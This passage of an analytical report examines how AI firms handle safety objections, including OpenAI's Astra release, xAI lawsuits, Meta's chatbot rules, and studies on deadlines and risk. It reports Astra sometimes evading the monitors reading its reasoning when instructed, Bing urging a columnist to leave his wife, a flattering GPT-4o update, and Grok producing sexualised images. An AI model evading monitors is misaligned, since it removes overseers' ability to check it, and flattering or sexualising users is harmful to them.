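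She opposed the mode before she was dismissed, but the timing alone does not show that her opposition was the cause. The colleague's complaint could be genuine, mistaken or a pretext. It would help to know when he made it, who investigated it and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. Without such records, the case shows only that OpenAI dismissed a senior critic of a product its chief executive had announced, and that she denies the stated reason.

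### How OpenAI decides on launches in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company last rewrote in April 2025, sets its rules for the most serious risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published another document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews staff reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so it can overrule the group without breaking any rule. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to what rivals release.

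A committee of the board has the authority to stop a release, which the group lacks. In September 2024, Peters reported in The Verge that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed its safety concerns. Zico Kolter chaired the committee, which shared oversight of launches with the full board. The committee learns about safety evaluations through briefings from company leaders. McCauley testified that the earlier board had also depended on leaders to keep it informed, and that its members had come to doubt what Altman told them.

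OpenAI tightened its rules in the summer of 2026 after an accident in July, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level of its framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

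OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new procedure for alarms during training and testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

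This requires people to justify continuing rather than stopping, the opposite of what happened with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. However, the procedure applies to work inside the company, and pausing that is easier than postponing a product that customers expect.

Astra was the first major release to test the stricter approach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and had restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cybersecurity work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI relied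 on other safeguards to catch the rest, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra-class models now undergo an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, that can block even internal use. It also says that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes succeeded when researchers instructed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. This result could have supported a longer delay, but OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely to violate safety restrictions and released it with additional monitoring.

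Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for applying it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

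These documents describe OpenAI's procedures in much more detail than its internal arguments. Neither September announcement about Astra gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or says whether any safety staff wanted to wait longer.

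## What is documented at xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. Three years later, a former engineer sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him for insisting on safety measures. Most of the evidence about xAI comes from that lawsuit and from anonymous former employees. The evidence about Meta is stronger because it includes an internal document that the company has confirmed as genuine. The best-known episodes at Microsoft and Google date from early 2023, when both were hurrying to release chatbots after the success of ChatGPT.

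### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024, rose to a senior position within months and led work on research tools for Grok, the company's chatbot. He lost his job in September 2025. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, by encouraging discrimination or helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

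Kim says Musk expected xAI to carry out appropriate safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim asked for. Kim planned to present safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports his allegation that Ba met him before the presentation and fired him without a clear explanation.

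If this is true, it fits Zohar and Luria's theory that employees learn the real priorities from the supervisor they deal with every day. It fits less well with a simple story in which a chief executive sets a value and everyone below follows it. Ba was also an unusually powerful supervisor. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes him as the co-founder who led both research and safety, so Kim had to take his objections to the person responsible for making Grok more capable. The presentation would have let Kim put his objections to other leaders.

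Kim's account of Musk's wishes also helps Kim's own case, because xAI would find it harder to call him insubordinate if he was doing what the chief executive wanted. Musk's messages to Ba could confirm or refute that account. But even a clear instruction from Musk would establish only xAI's declared value. The company's enacted value was whatever Ba rewarded if Musk never checked whether Ba had followed the instruction.

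Speed is only part of the motive that Kim attributes to Ba. The complaint alleges that xAI was moving too quickly, and eWeek reports a further claim that Ba tried to avoid safety testing that the European Union required for a model called Grok Code 1. But the complaint also says Ba would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse, which is a preference for capability. Kim gave another reason at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) quotes him as saying that his boss thought ensuring AI safety was useless because AI "will kill us all anyway". Someone who believed that would see little point in safety work even without a deadline.

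Kim told the council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. That claim would be easier to settle than Ba's motives, because payroll records could be checked. The company, now called SpaceXAI, had missed an earlier hearing and sent a witness only after the council subpoenaed it. The witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs, said under oath that she knew nothing about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she thought this was a lie. Castillo Madrid's testimony neither confirmed nor contradicted Kim's account.

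Kim has interests of his own, though they don't make his account false. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, announced him as its president the week before he sued, and he filed three days before SpaceX's planned IPO, when bad publicity could do the most damage. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment in June, and no ruling, settlement or formal answer from them is publicly known. His claims remain allegations, like Robert Gruendel's against Figure.

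### "Everyone's job is safety"

Ba left xAI on 10 February 2026, and by then six of the company's 12 founders had gone. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, Musk wrote on X that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge other reasons, and one said that many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a former employee who called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and another who said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship.

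These sources are anonymous, and people who have just left a company may be angry with it. They also contradict Kim about Musk. Both accounts could be right if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks but disliked limits on sexual or offensive speech, or if his views changed after Kim left. However, The Decoder also quotes a remark about xAI, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". That is hard to reconcile with a co-founder defying Musk on safety and keeping his job for another five months, unless Musk did not know or did not mind.

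One of the same former employees said xAI had been "iterating really fast" but had never made a large advance on its rivals. If so, xAI may have taken more risk for little progress, as Robbie Miller thought Uber had done with its test cars.

Musk responded to the criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). He added that safety at xAI was not a "fake department" without power, and that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either but made the safest car and the safest rocket.

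He has a point about powerless departments. Gruendel had the title of head of product safety at Figure, but by his account managers could ignore his requirements. Yet an engineer whose main job is to ship a feature has less time than a specialist to look for harm, and more to lose by finding it. It is also unclear who is at fault for a missed check if nobody in particular is responsible for safety. The NTSB criticised Uber's self-driving group for leaving the assessment of road-test risks to a manager with other duties.

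Musk's examples are also open to dispute. A jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 death. According to Claims Journal, Reuters reported in 2023 on at least 600 previously undisclosed workplace injuries at SpaceX, including amputations and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's urgency about getting people into space. These were injuries to workers rather than rocket failures, so they don't refute his claim about the rocket. SpaceX has defended its record and said it trains staff extensively.

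### Grok's sexual images

The clearest public failure at xAI began in late December 2025, when people on X started using Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group examined a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so its figure for children is extrapolated from roughly a hundred images in that sample. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but even a hundred such images would be serious.

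In early February 2026 The Washington Post reported, citing former employees and documents, that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual content while Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure of how many seconds people spent with it. According to the Post, safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures of children or celebrities. It also reported that xAI had only two or three people working on AI safety for most of 2025. That is close to the number Kim gave the council, although he could have been one of the newspaper's sources. If the Post is right, managers overruled safety staff on a danger that then materialised. Their reported motive was to hold users' attention, which is a form of production pressure that can exist without a rush to launch.

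Musk called the criticism an excuse for censorship and said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His denial covered only naked images, but many of the pictures at issue showed people in underwear or bikinis. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Days later it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

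The fix was incomplete. Nine months after xAI said it had dealt with the problem, Menin said at the October hearing that she had used Grok to create a sexualised image of herself "within seconds", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). One demonstration by a politician does not show how often Grok's safeguards fail. Castillo Madrid told Menin that the company's safety team could look into the incident. Her reply implies that xAI has a safety team again, or that Musk's statement in February was too sweeping.

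Women who say Grok made sexual images of them have brought a proposed class action. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or send it to Texas. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. In discovery, each side must hand over documents, which could show who approved the image tools and what warnings they had read.

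### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which told staff and contractors which chatbot answers were acceptable. It allowed chatbots to engage a child "in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The document noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal.

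Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the number of departments that had approved the standards.

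Rules like these can prevent an objection from arising. A contractor checking a chatbot's answers might find one that flirts with a 14-year-old. If the rules prohibited such answers, the contractor would report a fault, and a manager would have to fix it or decide to leave it. Meta's rule allows them, so the contractor marks the answer as acceptable. No manager has to overrule anyone, and the company records fewer errors than it would under a stricter rule.

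Some of Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots before this became public. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. In early 2024, senior child-safety staff argued against romantic companions that posed as minors. According to other messages, employees had pushed for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, and managers had refused and attributed the decision to Mark Zuckerberg. But Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, according to the messages. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

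Reuters also reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. If they are right, Zuckerberg was still enforcing "move fast", the motto he made famous, at least for this product. But his complaint about boredom was about what the chatbots were like, and doesn't necessarily show that he wanted them developed faster. Meta did not comment on Zuckerberg's instructions.

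In late August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. In October, it announced parental controls of the kind its staff had reportedly requested. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. For years, specialists had examined new features for dangers to privacy, children or the wider public before Meta released them. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of requirements that the team itself must confirm it has met.

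Meta said that it was simplifying its decision-making, that it would automate only low-risk decisions, and that people would still examine "novel and complex issues". This is a reasonable aim, since specialists who review minor design changes have less time for products such as chatbots. According to NPR's documents, however, Meta was considering wider automation, including in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster with less scrutiny would create higher risks.

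The 90% figure alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a year, 50 of which carry a serious risk, and the questionnaire sends 100 changes to human reviewers. If those 100 include 45 of the dangerous changes, five get through without a specialist seeing them. If product teams underrate the risks of their own work and the 100 include only 20 of the dangerous changes, 30 get through. In both cases, the company automates 90% of its reviews and can truthfully say that a person examined everything rated as high-risk. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to have specialists review a random sample of the automatic approvals and count how many they would have stopped.

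Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 and told staff that automation had taken over much of the work. This fits its culture page, where Meta promises to speed up projects by "methodically removing barriers". NPR did not report anyone citing "move fast" as the reason.

### Microsoft and Google in 2023

The most explicit written argument for putting speed first comes from Microsoft. In an internal email that The New York Times quoted in April 2023, Sam Schillace, a senior technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things that could be fixed later. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company to release a product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks.

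His advice depends on correctly separating faults that a company can fix later from those it can't. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot tested this in February 2023. In a long conversation, it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and within days Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The early release had exposed a fixable fault. The prediction about winning was less accurate, because Bing remained far behind Google in search. The email is good evidence of what one executive told colleagues, but it does not record anyone rejecting a safety objection.

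Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, in March 2023. According to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft had cut the team from about 30 people to seven the previous October. In a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation, a vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that pressure from top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI work. The recording links the cuts to speed more directly than anything known about xAI or Figure, though Montgomery was explaining a reorganisation, not responding to a warning about a particular product.

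The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried in March 2023 to stop the release of Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who directed the group responsible for such reviews, changed their recommendation. The newspaper's sources said she also played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead.

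Her last point matters more than the dispute about wording because, if she was right, Google asked its reviewers to describe Bard's dangers but not whether to release it, so they never had the authority to stop the release. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023 with a warning that it was an experiment and could be wrong. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google staff who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that its advice on scuba diving could have caused serious injury or death. Both sides agree that Gennai changed the recommendation, so this case is better documented than most cases of overruling, but they still disagree about her reasons.

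Microsoft and Google have since written more rules. In May 2024, after a federal review board criticised Microsoft's security culture, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft then made security part of every employee's performance review. Like the nuclear industry's definition of safety culture, this declared value ranks one aim above the others. It also ties that aim to rewards, but it concerns protection from hackers rather than all the harm a model can do. Microsoft has also kept erotic conversation out of its Copilot assistant, according to eWeek. Google adopted a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with tests for dangerous abilities in its most capable models. Earlier that year, it had broken up the group that reviewed Bard and moved much of the work to another department.

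### The forms an overruling takes

The cases at AI and robotics companies take four main forms, and some companies appear under more than one.

| Form | Cases | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker hears the objection and rejects it | OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update | Company admission |
| | Google's Bard | Press reports, partly confirmed by the manager involved |
| | Parental controls for Meta's chatbots | Internal messages filed in court |
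| | Grok's image tools | Anonymous accounts and documents |
| The company removes the reviewer | Kim at xAI; Gruendel at Figure | Allegations in lawsuits |
| | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Recording of a meeting |
| Someone skips the review, or tries to | Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Company admission and sworn testimony |
| | OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (the review went ahead) | Sworn testimony |
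| | European tests of Grok Code 1 | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| The rules leave nothing to object to | Meta's chatbot standards | Company admission |
| | Meta's automated reviews | Internal documents, partly confirmed by the company |

The quality of the evidence depends partly on what is being documented. Leaked documents can prove what a company's rules and review procedures were. When a company dismisses a reviewer, the two sides usually agree that it happened but dispute the reason, and the messages that would reveal the reason stay private unless a court orders their release.

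Strictly speaking, a company overrules safety staff only when it rejects an objection or removes a reviewer. A company that skips its reviews, or whose rules allow flirtatious answers to children, may never do either. Counting overruled safety staff would therefore make it look safer than a company that employs many reviewers and sometimes rejects their advice.

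## Does research show that stated values or time pressure change behaviour?

Cases from individual companies cannot show what would have happened under different values or a later deadline. To estimate that, researchers compare many companies or decisions. The most relevant studies are of large American firms, drug regulators and volunteers playing an online game, so their results apply only indirectly to AI and robotics companies.

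### Values on a website

In *The value of corporate culture* (2015), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales read the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, to test whether companies that advertise their values perform better. According to Chicago Booth, Zingales's business school, 85% of the sites described the company's values and 80% of the companies advertised innovation. They found no correlation between advertised values and profitability.

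The result was different for values that employees saw in practice. In surveys from 2007 to 2011, companies performed better when employees thought that managers were honest and ethical and that their actions matched their words. The main weakness, as Klein (2013) pointed out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, is that the data compare companies with one another rather than following each one over time. Honest managers may make a company successful, but employees may also think better of managers when the company is doing well.

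*The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), an early draft of the same research, found that the values companies advertised did not correlate with the values their employees, or even their managers, shared. But companies that spent more on research and development were more likely to advertise innovation. Published values can therefore reflect the kind of business a company is in without influencing its employees. For example, a robot maker may list speed as a value because its industry moves fast.

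In a larger study, *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Donald Sull's team compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with more than 1.2 million employee reviews on Glassdoor. For each of nine common values, they scored how much each company emphasised it and how favourably its employees wrote about it.

The emphasis score gave each value on a company's list an equal share, so one of four values counted for 25% and one of nineteen for about 5%. "Move Fast" would have counted for about 17% at Meta in 2022, when it had six values, and "Bias for Action" counts for about 6% at Amazon, which has sixteen. The second score was the share of employees mentioning a value who wrote about it positively. The team ranked companies against others in the same industry and found no meaningful correlation between the two scores.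 All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative, including the one for execution.

The reviews come from people who chose to write them, and they give opinions of a company's teamwork rather than measure it. A more serious problem is that companies may adopt a value because they lack it. If adding "collaboration" to its list of values improved a firm's teamwork from poor to average, a comparison of companies at one moment would show only an average firm that emphasises collaboration. To detect the improvement, researchers would have to follow companies before and after they changed their lists.

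Most of the values in these studies are also ones that no company would publicly reject, such as integrity, so claiming them reveals little about a company. But a company could sensibly advertise the opposite of "move fast", as the nuclear industry does when it asks people to proceed with deliberate care. A speed value may therefore be more informative about a company than "integrity" is, and the weak results for common values may not apply to it.

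### The priority that employees perceive

Zohar's theory of safety climate predicts that people act on the priorities they see managers enforce. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They compared workers' personal characteristics with factors in their surroundings. Of all the factors they examined, a work group's shared safety climate was the most strongly associated with accidents and injuries.

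That association could run in either direction. Suppose a pallet falls on a warehouse worker in January, and in June a survey asks the staff how much their managers care about safety. They will probably give lower ratings than they would have in December. A researcher who compares the June ratings with injuries over the previous year will find that a poor climate goes with more injuries, even though the injury damaged the climate. Comparing the June ratings with injuries from July onwards avoids that mistake.

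Jeremy Beus and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2010 that separated studies measuring safety climate before injuries from those measuring it afterwards. An organisation's safety climate predicted later injuries, but less well than past injuries predicted its safety climate. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Managers' perceived commitment to safety was the part of safety climate that predicted injuries most reliably.

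Measuring safety climate before counting injuries does not prove that climate causes them. A warehouse with badly designed shelves would have injuries both before and after the survey, and the earlier injuries could have given workers a low opinion of their managers. These studies also count harm to employees, who can see many of the dangers around them. An engineer may find it much harder to see the harm that a chatbot does to a stranger.

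### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast even slightly. eBay's share price fell 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Managers who are close to the target therefore have a strong reason to find a little extra profit.

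Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether companies' efforts to meet earnings expectations lead to more worker injuries. They matched companies' earnings to injury records for individual worksites that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, compiled from 2002 to 2011. Their sample had 35,350 observations from 868 firms, each covering one site for one year, according to the blog Metroforensics (2017), which reposted their summary.

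Injury rates were higher at firms that met or just beat the forecast than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The trade publication OHS Insider gives the rates as about one worker in 24 and one in 27, respectively. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences, the rate was 5% to 15% higher at firms that met or just beat the forecast.

They also examined how financial targets could lead to injuries. Among firms that just met the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. The link between just meeting the forecast and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This supports the idea that pressure does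 the most harm where managers have less reason to prevent injuries.

The study's main weakness is that it infers pressure from firms narrowly beating their earnings forecasts, without observing whether managers hurried their staff. A surge of orders could make employees work harder, raise injuries and lift earnings just past the forecast without any pressure from investors. However, the study may understate the effect, because its comparison group includes firms that pushed their workers hard and still missed the forecast.

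Attention from analysts can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found that firms with more analysts following them had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak. Their managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The two results are compatible, because analysts can set targets that managers strain to meet and also question how they met them.

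### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A 1992 law introduced deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. In exchange, the FDA gained the right to collect substantial fees from drug companies, and by 2008 these paid for about half the cost of its reviews. The FDA risked losing this money if it missed too many deadlines.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of 313 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The agency approved 97 of them within two months of the deadline. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14% of those drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others.

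The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* also reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, objected that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, an approval close to the deadline was hardly a sign of unusual haste. By the study's count, however, fewer than a third of approvals came in that period.

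Carpenter corrected the study a few months later. He admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, which alert doctors to a drug's most serious dangers, but said the FDA's records were also missing many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures, which run to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later received such a warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others.

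The correction reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. The new percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, for which the original figures implied about 6. With numbers this small, a few errors can change the result considerably.

A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), used more data and a better test of timing. It examined when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs since 1950. Under the new law, urgent drugs had a six-month deadline. The chance that the FDA would approve an urgent drug still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, it had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth. Approvals of ordinary drugs bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve months. After the deadline became ten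 months in 1997, they bunched in the tenth. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions.

The evidence that deadlines also made the decisions worse is good but less conclusive. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. (Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Carpenter and his colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the manufacturer's experience. They suggested that hurried reviewers had too little time at the end to settle a drug's label and plan for its risks.

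But a drug with doubtful evidence may reach the deadline because it takes longer to review, in which case its later safety problems would come from the drug and not from the rush. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) reported a study by FDA staff in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They found that most of the easily quantified information from a review did not predict later safety problems, and concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee them. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by another team, published in the medical journal JAMA the same year, which examined 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and also found more safety problems after approvals near a deadline. The cause of this association is still in dispute.

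Deadlines not set by law may have a similar effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that nearly 19% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects, although the American estimate was only marginally significant in the stricter analysis. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose before the Lunar New Year.

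Cohen and his colleagues think that regulators were rushing to finish pending reviews before the end of the year. They found no sign that the drugs approved in December were more novel, or that companies had timed their applications to arrive in a busy month. They could not measure how many patients benefited from the approvals, so they left open whether the rush did more harm than good.

Drug reviewers resemble a company's safety staff more than its product managers, because their job is to look for harm. If the deadline studies are right, time pressure can weaken a safety review even when nobody overrules the reviewers. This apparently happened in December without an official target or a slogan in favour of speed.

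### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and put them in pairs to play a game in which each person acted as a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

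Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds would face a risk of 5%, 30% or 45%.

The table gives a player's expected earnings if neither player ever changes their choice.

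| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, a player earns more by doing the same as the rival. Both players do far better if both are safe, but a safe player whose rival is unsafe ends up with almost nothing.

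Small shortcuts are even more tempting than constant recklessness. A player who chooses unsafe once against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99.

The analysis covered 338 people, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support either of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions: that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played.

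They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In one of their simpler models, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This figure describes an association rather than a proven effect, because they had not planned the analysis in advance and each choice depended on everything that had happened before it.

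The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. Being behind was associated with significantly more unsafe choices in only one of the four models that included a player's position in the race, and only when both players had just chosen safe. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful.

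The game captures some features of a commercial race, such as a large reward for finishing first, an uncertain end and a rival whose risk-taking seems to require a response. But each player decided alone, with no safety staff to consult or overrule. Players could see exactly what their rival had chosen, whereas companies often have to guess how carefully their competitors test. Players who lost faced no risk, but a robot can injure someone even if its maker is in last place. The players also risked only their own bonus. An executive might be more careful than the players, because a death would be far worse than losing a few pounds, or less careful, because somebody else would suffer the harm.

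### What about "move fast" itself?

Companies' published values predicted very little in these studies, while the priorities employees perceived and the deadlines people faced predicted more. The contrast is suggestive, but the studies measured different outcomes. Researchers compared published values with profits and employee reviews, and compared perceived priorities and deadlines with injuries or dangerous drugs. Published values might predict injuries even if they do not predict profits. A fair test would compare all three with the same record of harm.

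None of these studies tested "move fast" or any other speed slogan. Sull's team came closest, because agility was one of the nine values it studied. Employees did not rate companies that advertised agility as noticeably more agile, which makes it seem less likely that advertising it would be enough to make a company reckless. But the team did not examine whether agile companies were less safe. None of the studies counted how often managers overruled safety staff either, so managers could still use a slogan to win arguments without the effect appearing in the results.

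Researchers could adapt the race game to test whether stated values change behaviour. Half of the pairs would first read company principles that praise speed, and the other half would read principles that put safety first, with the same payoffs for everyone. If the first group took more risks, the principles would have had an effect separate from the payoffs. The 2026 experiment cannot isolate this effect because every player read in the instructions that developing faster would bring them closer to supremacy.

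It would be harder to isolate the effect of stated values inside real companies, because a company that rewrites its values often changes other things at the same time. When Uber rewrote its values in 2017, for example, it also replaced its chief executive.

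## Are the values the cause, or is it competition and money?

A company that tells its staff to move fast usually also has investors who want growth, rivals close behind it and a founder who chose that value. When its managers overrule safety staff, the company's values may have shaped the decision. The values may also just describe what investors and rivals would have forced the company to do anyway, or the founder's temperament may explain both the values and the decision. Researchers can test predictions from each explanation by comparing companies.

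| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Values shape decisions | Companies in the same market treat safety differently, in line with their values | A company that declares safety first gives way to the same pressure as the others |
| Values announce what investors and rivals force | Companies in the same market behave alike, and loosen their safety commitments when rivals get close | A company gives up time or sales for safety while its rivals press on |
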